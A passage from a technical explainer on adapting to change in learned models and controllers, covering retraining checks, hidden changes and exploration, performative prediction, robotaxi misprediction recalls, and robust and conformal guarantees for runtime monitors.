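The results for the two simulated robots are averages over ten and nine runs. In a further run with the four-legged robot, the training measures never settled and the system ended the attempt. The study did not test an agent that kept the old data, so it does not show that excluding the data was the best choice. Domberg and Schildbach argue that if the car had kept training on old data, it might have continued to take corners too fast after it lost grip. But the loss of grip was a fairly small change that lowered the reward by about 20%, and Yang's result with mildly increased gravity suggests that old data can help after a small change. Domberg and Schildbach also accept that their agent may forget earlier skills and have to relearn them if the old conditions returned.

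The agent has to act to collect new data, and it will make mistakes while its model and policy are still wrong. The real car repeatedly came too close to the walls and crashed before it adapted.

### Checking a new model before using it

A program can reduce this risk by testing a retrained model before giving it control. The digital twin of Chen and colleagues keeps using the existing model while it trains a copy. In their first example, a simple simulated system, it collects 100 observations after an alarm, trains the copy and then collects 30 more to compare the two models. The copy replaces the existing model only if its errors are lower by a statistically significant margin.

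In one run, the system changed at step 200, the detector raised an alarm at step 207, and the new model took over at step 356. The program then had to recalibrate the detector, because the new model had a different normal pattern of errors. This took another 700 steps, until step 1,056, and a second change during that time could have gone unnoticed. The researchers assume that another drastic change does not follow so soon.

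The way the program retrains the copy also affects how well the detector works afterwards, so a copy can pass its own test and still leave the agent less able to notice the next change. The researchers preferred low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones (here 2,670 alongside a network of about 187,000). With it, the recalibrated detector found the second change in all 30 runs and raised false alarms in three. When the program retrained every weight, the detector missed the second change in nine runs. When it retrained only the last layer, the detector raised false alarms in 23.

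The drawback of waiting for a tested model is that the outdated one stays in control. Over the whole first example, programs that updated a few weights after every observation generally followed their target more closely and broke fewer limits than those that waited.

Waiting worked better in a simulation of metal 3D printing. The properties of the metal changed gradually over 200 steps, and the controller had to keep the pool of molten metal from becoming too deep. The pool exceeded its maximum depth in 15.5% of steps with tested updates, 18% with an update at every step and 46% with no updates. Updating at every step also made the temperature overshoot at the start of new layers, possibly because the model had adapted too closely to the latest data. Waiting probably also did less harm because the change was gradual, so the old model did not become badly wrong all at once.

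The test compares the new model only with the old one, so a copy can pass and still be too inaccurate for safe control. The test also covers only recent conditions. In a printing run without the depth limit, the detector raised another alarm at step 4,871 even though the metal was no longer changing. The nozzle had risen as the part grew, and the model had trained mostly on data from lower heights.

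If the updated model fails its test three times in a row, the system can stop and ask for human help. Stopping is a fallback, a simple action for when an agent can no longer trust its model. Whether a fallback is available affects how much an agent should try to relearn. Domberg and Schildbach compare a factory inspection robot with a damaged joint to a rover stuck on another planet. The inspection robot only needs to learn to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. The rover can't expect a mechanic, so it may have to keep experimenting even at the risk of further damage.

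## Which changes stay hidden from the agent?

A detector can find a change only if the change alters what the agent observes, and the agent's own behavior sometimes prevents this. An agent gets no new data about an option it never uses, such as a rival alarm service that has become more reliable. A change can also stay hidden in a part of the system that the agent uses all the time.

### Two systems with identical data

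Suppose an agent controls x, the difference between a room's temperature and its target. At each step,

next x = a × x + b × action + noise

Here a is the share of the difference that would remain without any action, and b is the strength of the heating and cooling. The agent always chooses the action −0.5 × x, so

next x = (a − 0.5b) × x + noise

The data therefore determine only a − 0.5b, which equals 0.5 for both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (a, b) = (0.75, 0.5). If the room changes from the first pair to the second, every sequence of observations has the same probability as before, so no detector can detect the change, however long it runs.

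*Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) explains that the same problem arises whenever the action is a fixed multiple of the state. For larger systems, where a and b are matrices, *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) describes the set of systems that an operator cannot tell apart under a given feedback rule.

The model's error appears when the policy changes. If engineers want faster corrections and switch to the action −x, a model with a = 1 and b = 1 predicts that only noise will remain after one step. In the changed room, a quarter of the temperature's difference from its target also remains. That error is mild, but the old data fit a room with a = 2.5 and b = 4 equally well. In that room, the new policy would multiply the difference by −1.5 at every step, and the temperature would swing further and further from its target.

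### When a hidden change does harm

As long as the agent keeps its policy, its predictions stay correct, but a better policy may now exist. Suppose the penalty at each step is x² + 2 × action² and the noise has a variance of 1. In the original room, the best policy is −0.5x, with an average penalty of 2.00 per step. In the changed room, the best policy is about −0.28x, which lowers the average to 1.84. The agent keeps averaging 2.00, exactly as its outdated model predicts, so it can't detect the change from its penalties either.

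*Controller Identifiability* (2026) examines when changes that are invisible under the best policy also leave that policy the best. They do if actions carry no penalty. The best policy in the original room is then −x, which cancels the whole difference. The only invisible changes are those that keep a equal to b, such as (0.75, 0.75), and −x remains the best policy after all of them. A change to (0.75, 0.5) would leave a quarter of the difference uncorrected, which the agent could observe. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) shows that this guarantee fails in a one-dimensional system as soon as actions carry a penalty, unless a is zero.

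### Acting in order to learn

The agent can reveal the change by adding a small random probe to each action:

next x = (a − 0.5b) × x + b × probe + noise

The agent knows its own probes, so it can estimate b from the room's response to them and then work out a. According to *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* (2015), such probes can in principle always make the parameters identifiable. The paper studies an alternative, switching between feedback rules. If the agent sometimes uses −0.4x, the next difference averages 0.60x in the original room and 0.55x in the changed one.

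Control engineers call an input persistently exciting if it keeps varying in enough independent ways to determine all the model's parameters. Good control tends to make this condition harder to meet, because the agent's actions barely vary once it holds the temperature near its target. The data then contain little information about how the room would respond to other actions.

In the early 1960s, Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term "dual control" for choosing actions both for their immediate effect and for what they will reveal. Most adaptive controllers instead use certainty equivalence, which means they act as if their latest estimates were correct. Such a controller can get stuck on wrong estimates. If it estimates that a = 1 and b = 1, it chooses −0.5x, and the data then match those estimates even in the changed room. An optimal dual controller would have to plan how each action will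 affect its later estimates, which takes too much computation in all but small problems. Engineers therefore often add probes to a certainty-equivalent controller.

### What exploration costs

In the room example, probes with a standard deviation of 0.1 raise the average cost by 0.04 per step, or 2%. After the change to (0.75, 0.5), they produce about 0.00125 nats of evidence per step, nearly the same as when the alarm service's failure rate rises from 4% to 5%. With one false alarm per 100,000 steps, detecting the change takes about 3,000 steps. Doubling the probes' standard deviation would quadruple the evidence, but it would also raise the added cost to 0.16 per step, which is as much as the agent loses by missing the change.

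Researchers use regret to measure how much worse an agent performs in total than one that knows the system from the start. If every invisible change is harmless, the smallest achievable regret grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Otherwise it grows with the square root, as *Controller Identifiability* and *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* explain. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, regret would be about 14 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

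Exploration can hurt performance especially badly when the best policy operates close to instability, according to *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022). The effects of disturbances and probes then fade slowly. The variance of the probes' accumulated effect is about 1.3 times that of a single step's effect if half of any difference remains after each step, and 50 times if 99% remains.

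The average increase in failures is also a poor measure of risk when one mistake can injure someone. The medical-assistance program could send 1% of its alarms to the rival service. If that service fails in 5% of calls and the current one in 4%, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but a patient may be relying on an alarm that fails. The program would also need 50,000 alarms to collect 500 observations of the rival service. Test alarms that no patient depends on would avoid the danger, provided the rival service handles them like real ones.

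An agent that cannot explore safely can still trust its predictions for the policy it has been using, as long as its detectors detect no change. It needs new evidence before it switches to another policy.

### Dynamics that the model leaves out

Probing can itself be dangerous if the model lacks part of the system. In the 1970s, researchers proved that certain adaptive controllers would approach optimal performance in the long run (*Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, 2021). Such designs rest on ideal assumptions, including that the true system is no more complex than the model (*Adaptive Control*, 2024). In 1981, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed what can happen when this assumption fails.

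In their best-known example, the model describes a system that responds to commands with a lag of about one second. The real system has an additional part that reacts within a fraction of a second. This part follows slow commands almost perfectly, so data from calm operation fit the model well. To correct errors, the controller feeds back the system's output multiplied by a factor called the gain. In the model, every positive gain is safe, and a gain of 1 produces the intended behaviour. In the real system, the additional part delays the corrections, and with a gain above about 17 they arrive so late that they amplify oscillations instead of suppressing them.

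The adaptive rule adjusts the gain as long as the output differs from its target. A rapidly varying command or a small, persistent disturbance can leave an error that no gain removes. The rule may then keep raising the gain until the system becomes unstable. The model is misspecified, because no setting of its parameters describes the real system. A later section covers how misspecification affects Bayesian learners.

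The counterexample drew many replies. According to Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, most gave only qualitative guarantees or guarantees that held only near certain conditions, and they often relied on persistent excitation. Hussain and colleagues' own solution limits the gain. The limit must be high enough to control every system that the engineers consider possible, and low enough that the ignored dynamics remain stable when the gain reaches it. The researchers proved that the output then stays bounded for any bounded command, and that the system in the counterexample meets their conditions. However, bounded output can still be far from its target, and engineers need to know something about the ignored dynamics to choose the limit.

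A larger model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that an adaptive controller remains stable if the unmodelled part of the system stays below a threshold. A larger neural network may model more of the system, but it can also respond more sharply to small differences in its inputs, which lowers the threshold.

### Changes that the agent causes

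Sometimes the agent's own predictions change the environment. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. Suppose a payment service fails in 2% of attempts when programs rarely retry. If programs expect more failures, they retry more and overload the service, so each percentage point of predicted failures adds ε points to the actual rate. Retraining on the latest data then gives

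new prediction = 2% + ε × old prediction

If ε is 0.5, the predictions go from 2% to 3% to 3.5% and settle at 4%. If ε is 1.2, they go from 2% to 4.4% to 7.3% and keep rising until the service collapses.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which repeated retraining settles:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, when the model's parameters change by one unit. This distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. The training loss has curvature of at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope changes as the data or the parameters change. With squared error, as in the payment example, γ equals β, so ε has to be below 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ.

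If ε is too large, retraining may never settle. One of the paper's examples works like a traffic forecast that every driver believes. If the forecast predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and the jam doesn't happen. The retrained forecast predicts a clear road, so drivers return and cause a jam. Neither forecast can come true, so retraining keeps switching between them.

Real environments usually change for outside reasons too. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) assumes that a share α of the data comes from a source the model does not influence. The condition then becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), so if half the data comes from outside, retraining can settle with up to twice as much feedback. The payment predictions with ε = 1.2 would then settle. But the outside source may also drift, which moves the point where retraining would settle. The paper's bound on the resulting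 loss grows with the total distance this point moves, so retraining on the latest data works well when the outside source changes slowly and may fail when it changes fast and unpredictably.

### Why a settled model can be a bad one

Once retraining has settled, the model's predictions fit the data, so a detector that monitors prediction errors detects nothing. In the payment example, programs predict and observe a failure rate of 4%, although they cause half of those failures.

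Perdomo and colleagues proved that the settled model is close to the best one if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is not too sensitive to the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which retraining settles on the worst possible model. Their example is abstract, but it fits a shop that chooses its opening hours h, where 1 is a full day:

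profit = h × (revenue per hour) − h²/2

The second term is the cost of staff, which rises faster as the hours get longer. Customers come more often to a shop that is usually open, so revenue per hour is 0.8h. The shop's model treats revenue per hour as fixed, and under that assumption the best h equals the latest revenue per hour. After a full day with revenue of 0.8 per hour, the shop cuts its hours to 0.8. Revenue per hour then falls to 0.64, the shop cuts its hours to 0.64, and so on until it closes.

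The actual profit is 0.8h² − 0.5h², or 0.3h², so every other choice would have been better than closing. The final prediction of no revenue is still correct. The shop meets the condition for retraining to settle, since ε is 0.8 and γ/β is 1.

To avoid this outcome, the shop needs to know how its hours affect revenue, and it can learn this only by trying different hours. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that first estimates how the model affects the data and then chooses the best model given that effect. The first stage is another form of probing, with the same drawbacks and dangers.

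### Good directions without a good map

The usual tests of a learned model can also miss a fault because they resemble the model's training data. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, without showing them a map. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible.

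The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly a third of the routes. The fall from 99% to 69% therefore suggests that a single detour usually made the shortest-route model fail.

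Checking whether a model's next turn is legal is a weak test because many different positions allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A perfect model would score 1. The model trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. The street map they drew from the random-walk model's routes contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the models were far from having learned the real map.

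Later work revised this conclusion for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model's internal activity and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activity to move the taxi to another intersection, and the model usually chose the correct turn from there.

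The model fails because it sometimes loses track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and the pattern for the current one weakens when the taxi has made many turns but is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of a test with longer routes. When the researchers artificially strengthened the correct pattern, the share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

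The shortest-route model had a different fault. The same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activity, so the model had never learned much of the map. According to Beckmann and colleagues, Vafa and others found in 2025 that sequence models tend to group together states that allow the same next moves. The random-walk model does this too, which makes it more robust because its next turn is still legal if it confuses two intersections with the same legal turns.

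Beckmann and colleagues consider training data the most important influence on how well such models represent their environment. Shortest routes include few of the turns a driver could take, much as the policy −0.5x gives only one response to each temperature. Random walks are inefficient as directions, but they provide the variation a model needs to handle a detour.

### A bus whose front was out of sight

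On March 23, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco that had front and rear sections connected by a joint. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes how the car mispredicted the bus's movement. The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop in front of it. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section blocked the view of the front one. The bus then slowed down, but the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow. The car braked too late to avoid the collision.

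Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on January 12, ten weeks earlier. It could cause a misprediction only if the car saw both sections and then lost sight of the front one, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. Cruise reported no other collision from this cause. Ten weeks of otherwise normal driving were therefore little evidence that the model could handle this situation. Cruise updated its cars two days after the crash and recalled the earlier software, which had been running on 300 vehicles.

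Other companies have since recalled software for mispredictions. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, and a second Waymo car hit the same truck several minutes later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that the software may have mispredicted the truck's motion because of the unusual angle. The second car could not benefit from the first collision because Waymo did not begin updating its cars until nine days later.

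Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers 270 vehicles whose software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car creeping out of a driveway. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas predicted that such a car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other car stopped to yield, as Claims Journal (2025) reported, and the two collided. The robotaxi therefore had to predict a driver who was reacting to it.

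Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later, its simulations and analysis showed that the fault mattered only above 40 miles per hour. Zoox then allowed the vehicles back onto slower roads while it prepared and tested an update, but kept them off faster roads until it had installed the update.

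## What can be guaranteed if the model's error has a known limit?

After its crash, Zoox limited its robotaxis to speeds at which the fault it had found did no harm. Engineers can also plan around errors they have not found, if they know how large those errors can be. They replace the single run-time model with a set of models, assume one of them is correct, and choose actions that work acceptably even under the worst model in the set.

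### Planning for the worst model

Suilen and colleagues call an MDP with such a set an uncertain MDP, but many researchers call it a robust MDP. The set usually contains every model whose probabilities lie within the intervals of an interval model. The planner evaluates each policy under the worst probabilities for that policy that the intervals allow. The robust policy is the one that performs best in this evaluation. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, its average performance can't be worse than the planner calculated.

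Suppose a program can send a payment through either of two providers. At provider A, a payment succeeds immediately, fails immediately, or times out. If it times out, the program retries once.

| Event at provider A | Lowest probability | Estimate | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt succeeds | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| First attempt times out | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| First attempt fails | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
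| Retry fails | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

According to the estimates, a payment fails with probability 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.03. To find the worst case, the planner works backwards from the end:

1. A retry fails with probability 0.3 at worst, so a time-out is 0.3 times as bad as a failure.
2. The planner gives each result of the first attempt its lowest probability. These add up to 0.94, which leaves 0.06 to assign.
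3. It assigns as much of this as possible to the worst result. Failure takes 0.03 and reaches its limit of 0.04. The other 0.03 goes to time-outs, which rise to 0.06.

The worst-case probability of a failed payment is therefore 0.04 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.058. Using the highest probability for both failures and time-outs would give 0.064, but the probabilities of the three results would then add up to at least 1.02. In a larger model, the planner repeats these steps for every state and action and chooses the action with the best worst case in each state.

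Now suppose that provider B fails in 3.5% to 4.5% of payments, with an estimate of 4%. A planner that uses only the estimates chooses A, because 3% is less than 4%, but a robust planner compares the worst cases and chooses B, because 4.5% is less than 5.8%.

The calculation lets the adversary change the probabilities at every step, so the guarantee holds despite drift as long as the probabilities stay within their intervals, even if the drift goes undetected and nobody updates the model. However, the adversary can also combine probabilities that never occur together. For example, if provider A's retries fail often only when time-outs are rare, the true worst case is better than 5.8%.

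Intervals protect against wrong numbers but not against missing structure, because the adversary can't use a transition or a state that the model lacks.

### Intervals from data

Engineers can calculate intervals from observations using Hoeffding's inequality. If a program observes N independent calls to a service with a fixed failure rate, then with probability at least 1 − γ, the true rate differs from the observed one by at most

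h = √(ln(2/γ) / 2N)

The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) interval. With 1,000 calls and 99% confidence, γ is 0.01 and h is about 0.051, or 5.1 percentage points.

This is far too wide for the medical-assistance system. If its analysis service fails in 0.15% of calls, the alarm service's failure rate has to stay below about 4.173%. If 40 of 1,000 alarm calls fail, the interval runs from 0% to 9.1%. At 9.1%, the probability of a failed alarm after an analysis is about 0.011, more than twice the limit of 0.005. To certify the requirement at an observed rate of 4%, the program has to reduce h to 0.173 points, which takes nearly 890,000 calls.

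Hoeffding's inequality needs so many calls mainly because it allows for results as variable as those of a service that fails half the time. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) mentions the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is specific to yes-or-no results. With that bound, roughly 90,000 calls would be enough, which is a tenth as many but still a lot for a service that raises medical alarms.

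A guarantee for a whole model requires all its intervals to be right at once, so the permitted error rate γ is usually divided among them. With 100 transitions and 99% confidence overall, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.0001, and 1,000 observations then give a margin of 7.0 points, compared with 5.1 for a single interval at 99% confidence. The number of transitions therefore affects the margin much less than the number of observations in the least-visited states. A state visited ten times has a margin of about 70 points, so its intervals rule out very little.

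### Why these intervals fail when the source changes

Suilen and colleagues write that PAC guarantees "lose all meaning" when the underlying distribution changes. Suppose the program has recorded a million calls to the alarm service with a 4% failure rate. The interval's upper end is 4.16%, so the program certifies the requirement. The failure rate then jumps to 5%. After another 1,000 calls, the interval still runs from about 3.84% to 4.16%. It excludes the true rate, and the program still certifies a requirement that the system now violates. The interval describes the average failure rate over all recorded calls, but the requirement depends on the current rate.

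Engineers can restore the guarantee if they know how fast the rate can change. The program then counts only recent calls and widens the interval by the largest error drift could have caused. If the rate never moves faster than one percentage point per 10,000 calls, the narrowest interval with 99% confidence uses about the last 14,000 calls. Its margin is 2.1 points, with 1.4 for chance and 0.7 for drift. This interval stays valid while the service changes, but its margin is about twelve times what the medical-assistance system can tolerate.

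### Monitors that cannot see the state

So far, the program has known which state it is in, but a monitor often sees only sensor readings. Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, build monitors for this case from interval hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states produce observations. From the observations, the monitor calculates the risk that the system will break a safety rule within a fixed number of steps. The interval version has ranges for its probabilities, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any model within those ranges allows.

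One of their examples has three states. The starting state looks blue, and the other two, one harmless and one unsafe, both look orange. From there, the system moves to the unsafe state with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise to the harmless one. After blue and then orange, the monitor reports a risk of 0.3. The system returns from the harmless state to the starting state half the time but never leaves the unsafe state, so a second orange in a row raises the highest possible risk to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46.

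Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that has the true probabilities. They prove that the interval monitor is cautious if the true model lies within its intervals. However, they learn the intervals with the linearly updating method, which guarantees the right probabilities only in the limit of unlimited data. With finite data, the true model may lie outside the intervals, and then the proof doesn't apply.

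Ordinary sampling also leaves wide intervals for rarely visited states. Skurka and colleagues address this with conformance testing, in which a program samples sequences of observations and calculates the highest and lowest risk for each. If the average gap between the two is too large, the program collects more runs that resemble the sequences with large gaps, updates the intervals and tests again.

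The monitors were tested on simulated systems, including an aircraft landing on a runway with ground traffic and a robot observing another robot. In one version of the robot task, a monitor with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, usually by a small amount. The interval monitor almost always overestimated the risk. The table gives the average error rates over all possible alarm thresholds. The missed-alarm rates are high because the average includes very high thresholds, at which monitors rarely raise an alarm.

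| Monitor | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 76.1% | 17.0% |
| Single probabilities | 76.1% | 17.1% |
| Intervals | 70.6% | 21.4% |

On these averages, the monitor with single probabilities looks as good as the ideal one. The researchers therefore built another system with states that almost never occur. With few examples of these states, the monitor with single probabilities sometimes rated very dangerous situations as low-risk. The interval monitor's ranges stayed wide for these states, so it overestimated the risk instead.

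Conformance testing helped most in a version of the robot task in which the learner could not use some of the system's variables. It reduced false alarms from 15.3% to 12.2%, while missed alarms rose from 70.0% to 76.5%. Both changes brought the monitor closer to the ideal one, which had rates of 8.0% and 83.1%. Conformance testing made little difference on one of the landing tasks.

Leaving out variables can also make the cautious interval monitor underestimate risk. This happened for some sequences in a snakes-and-ladders game, because no choice of probabilities could make up for the missing states. On the largest landing tasks, every learned monitor was far from ideal. All the tests used the system that had supplied the training runs, so they don't show how the monitors would perform in a changed environment.

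### Correcting prediction errors for a known shift

Agents with neural world models rarely have the list of states that interval models need, but they can use conformal prediction, which needs only past prediction errors. Suppose engineers want a limit that the next error has at least an 80% chance of staying within. They run the system 500 times, record the model's error in each run, and take the 401st smallest error as the limit. If the next run comes from the same source as these 500, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at least an 80% chance of falling at or below the limit.

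The method works for any model, but a worse model has larger errors and so a higher limit. The 80% is an average over all the sets of 500 runs that engineers might have collected. Lindemann and colleagues give a formula for how much the rate varies between sets. With 500 runs, the rate is usually between about 76% and 84%.

The guarantee no longer holds if the deployed system behaves differently from the one that supplied the errors. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by assuming a limit ε on the distance between the two systems. The method allows several measures of distance. With total variation, the easiest to follow, an error limit that holds in 80% + ε of the design-time runs holds in at least 80% of the deployed ones.

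With K recorded errors and a permitted failure rate δ, the corrected limit is the error at position

K × (1 + 1/K) × (1 − δ + ε)

in the sorted list, rounded up. For K = 500, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.172, this is the 487th smallest error instead of the 401st.

In the drone-swarm experiment, five simulated drones flew between 14 obstacles, and a neural network predicted the next 70 steps from the first 50. One drone had to avoid the ground and the obstacles and reach its goal in time. Zhao and colleagues expressed this requirement as a single number, the margin by which a flight meets it. The prediction error is the predicted margin minus the actual one. If the predicted margin is 5 metres and the corrected limit on the error is 3 metres, the monitor can guarantee a margin of at least 2 metres with probability 80%.

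The drones had a target speed of 6 at design time and 5.9 when deployed. Over 50 repetitions, the share of deployed flights that met the guarantee centred above 80% with the correction. Without it, the limits were lower and did not account for the slower flights. A more informative version gives a separate limit for each part of the requirement, so engineers can see which part is at risk. With this version, the share exceeded 80% even without the correction, because its limits were very conservative.

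### Why a 95% guarantee cannot survive a 5% shift

The correction no longer works once ε reaches the permitted failure rate. For a 95% guarantee, a shift of up to 4% requires a limit that holds in 99% of design-time runs. A shift of up to 5% requires a limit that holds in all of them, which no finite number of runs can establish.

| Largest shift (total variation) | Share of design-time errors the limit must cover | Fewest runs needed |
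|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 19 |
| 2% | 97% | 33 |
| 4% | 99% | 99 |
| 4.9% | 99.9% | 999 |
| 5% or more | 100% | No number is enough |

No formula, however clever, could give a 95% guarantee when the shift is 6%. A shift of that size allows the deployed system to behave in 6% of runs in a way that almost never occurred at design time, with errors of any size. Even a model that predicted every design-time run perfectly could therefore be badly wrong in more than 5% of deployed runs. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) state the same restriction in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*. In the drone experiment, the shift of 17.2% rules out any guarantee of 82.8% or more.

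Hashemi and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, to calculate the minimum share of real flights that a region will contain after a shift. If a region contains 95% of simulated flights, it contains at least 80% of real ones after a shift of up to 15%, and at least 70% after a shift of up to 25%. They tested the corrected error limits on a simulated quadcopter and an unstable oscillator, adding stronger random noise to imitate deployment.

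| System | Largest shift allowed | Guaranteed share of errors within the limit | Actual share with correction | Actual share without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 15% | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, more noise | 25% | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | 22.5% | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The corrected limits did better than guaranteed because stronger noise is not the worst possible change of its size. For the quadcopter, the region of predicted flight paths contained all 10,000 test flights with or without the correction, because the method for calculating the region is itself conservative. For the oscillator, the region contained 95.9% of the test runs with the correction and 56.5% without it.

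### Where does the limit come from?

All these guarantees depend on a limit that someone has to supply. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly, and suggest treating it as a setting that makes the monitor more robust, as in robust control. For their experiments, they estimated it by comparing prediction errors from design-time flights with errors from 500 deployed flights, and drew their test flights from the same 500. Hashemi and colleagues compared 300,000 runs from each of their two systems.

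Both teams did this to validate their methods, and it works for that purpose. But an engineer with 500 deployed flights would not need the correction, because ordinary conformal prediction could use the errors from those flights directly, and it needs as few as 4 runs for an 80% guarantee. The correction is needed more when there are only a handful of deployed flights, but those are too few to estimate ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the probability of one event to within about 5 percentage points at 99% confidence takes 1,000 runs, and total variation depends on the probabilities of all events.

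ε is also hard to derive from knowledge of the system, because a change that looks small to an engineer can be large in total variation. The drones' target speed fell by less than 2%, yet ε was 17.2%. In another example, which simulates an aircraft's altitude, Zhao and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the random noise at each step from 3 to 3.5 feet. They used an ε of 14.2%, estimated from the prediction errors. The noise is independent at each of 106 steps, so the total variation distance between whole flights is much larger, about 74%. Either figure can serve as ε in the theory, but 74% would rule out the 80% guarantee they tested. An engineer who knew only the noise levels could calculate the larger figure but not the smaller one, which also depends on how the predictor responds to the noise.

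Lindemann and colleagues also describe versions of the method that use Wasserstein distances, which take into account how far outcomes move and are closer to what engineers know. In the simplest case, if a change can increase any prediction error by at most 2 centimetres, engineers add 2 centimetres to the limit. Another method applies when only the mix of situations changes, such as when a car is driven in rain more often than before. It gives more weight to past errors from rainy drives. But it assumes that the car behaves in rain as it did before, so it does not help when worn tyres change the car's response.

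A limit can also come from a contract or a physical constraint. If the supplier of the alarm service guarantees a failure rate of at most 4.1%, the probability of a failed alarm after an analysis is at most 0.12 × 0.041 = 0.00492. This meets the medical-assistance system's requirement without any observations, even if the failure rate changes, as long as it stays within the limit. The result depends on the supplier keeping its promise. The program can check this with a change detector, although a detector is slow to find a small breach.

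Engineers with no such limit can still use the formula to report how much change a guarantee allows for. For example, a monitor whose error limit covers 95% of design-time runs keeps an 80% guarantee up to a shift of 15%. They can use this figure to compare two designs or choose a safety margin, but it doesn't show whether the real shift is smaller.

### What caution costs

A wider set of models protects against more changes but leaves the agent fewer acceptable actions. In the payment example, the robust planner chose provider B, which raises the failure rate from 3% to 4% if the estimates were right. The interval monitor for the robots missed fewer alarms than the ideal monitor but raised about a quarter more false ones. If each alarm stops the robot, it will also make more unnecessary stops.

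A more accurate model allows less cautious guarantees. Zhao and colleagues compared three neural networks as predictors for the drone swarm. The least accurate one had the most widely spread errors, and its guaranteed margins were so cautious that they were little help in predicting how individual flights would turn out. The guarantee still held in 87% of test flights, against a target of 70%. Fidelity therefore determines how useful such a guarantee is, but not whether it holds.

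Caution can also prevent the agent from learning. Suilen and colleagues use a betting game in which the agent starts with 10 coins and wins each bet with a fixed probability, which it has to learn. If that probability is 0.8, staking all 10 coins on a single bet leaves the agent with 16 on average. But a robust policy does not bet while the interval for the probability extends below 0.5. With Hoeffding's inequality and 99% confidence, it takes about 30 observed bets to raise the lower end above 0.5, and an agent that follows the robust policy from the start never places them. Suilen and colleagues therefore have the agent collect data with an optimistic policy, which assumes the most favourable probabilities in the intervals, and use the robust policy after learning stops. This works in a simulator, where a lost bet does no harm, but a deployed agent's optimistic mistakes could do real harm.

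## What can be guaranteed if nobody knows how wrong the model is?

The guarantees in the previous section require a limit on the model's error, which engineers often cannot supply. They can get other guarantees from what the agent observes while it runs. A monitor can check at every step whether the system still fits the model. A program can widen its prediction ranges when too many observations fall outside them. A learning agent can restart its learning after a change, which limits how much reward it loses in total.

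### Checking every step against the model

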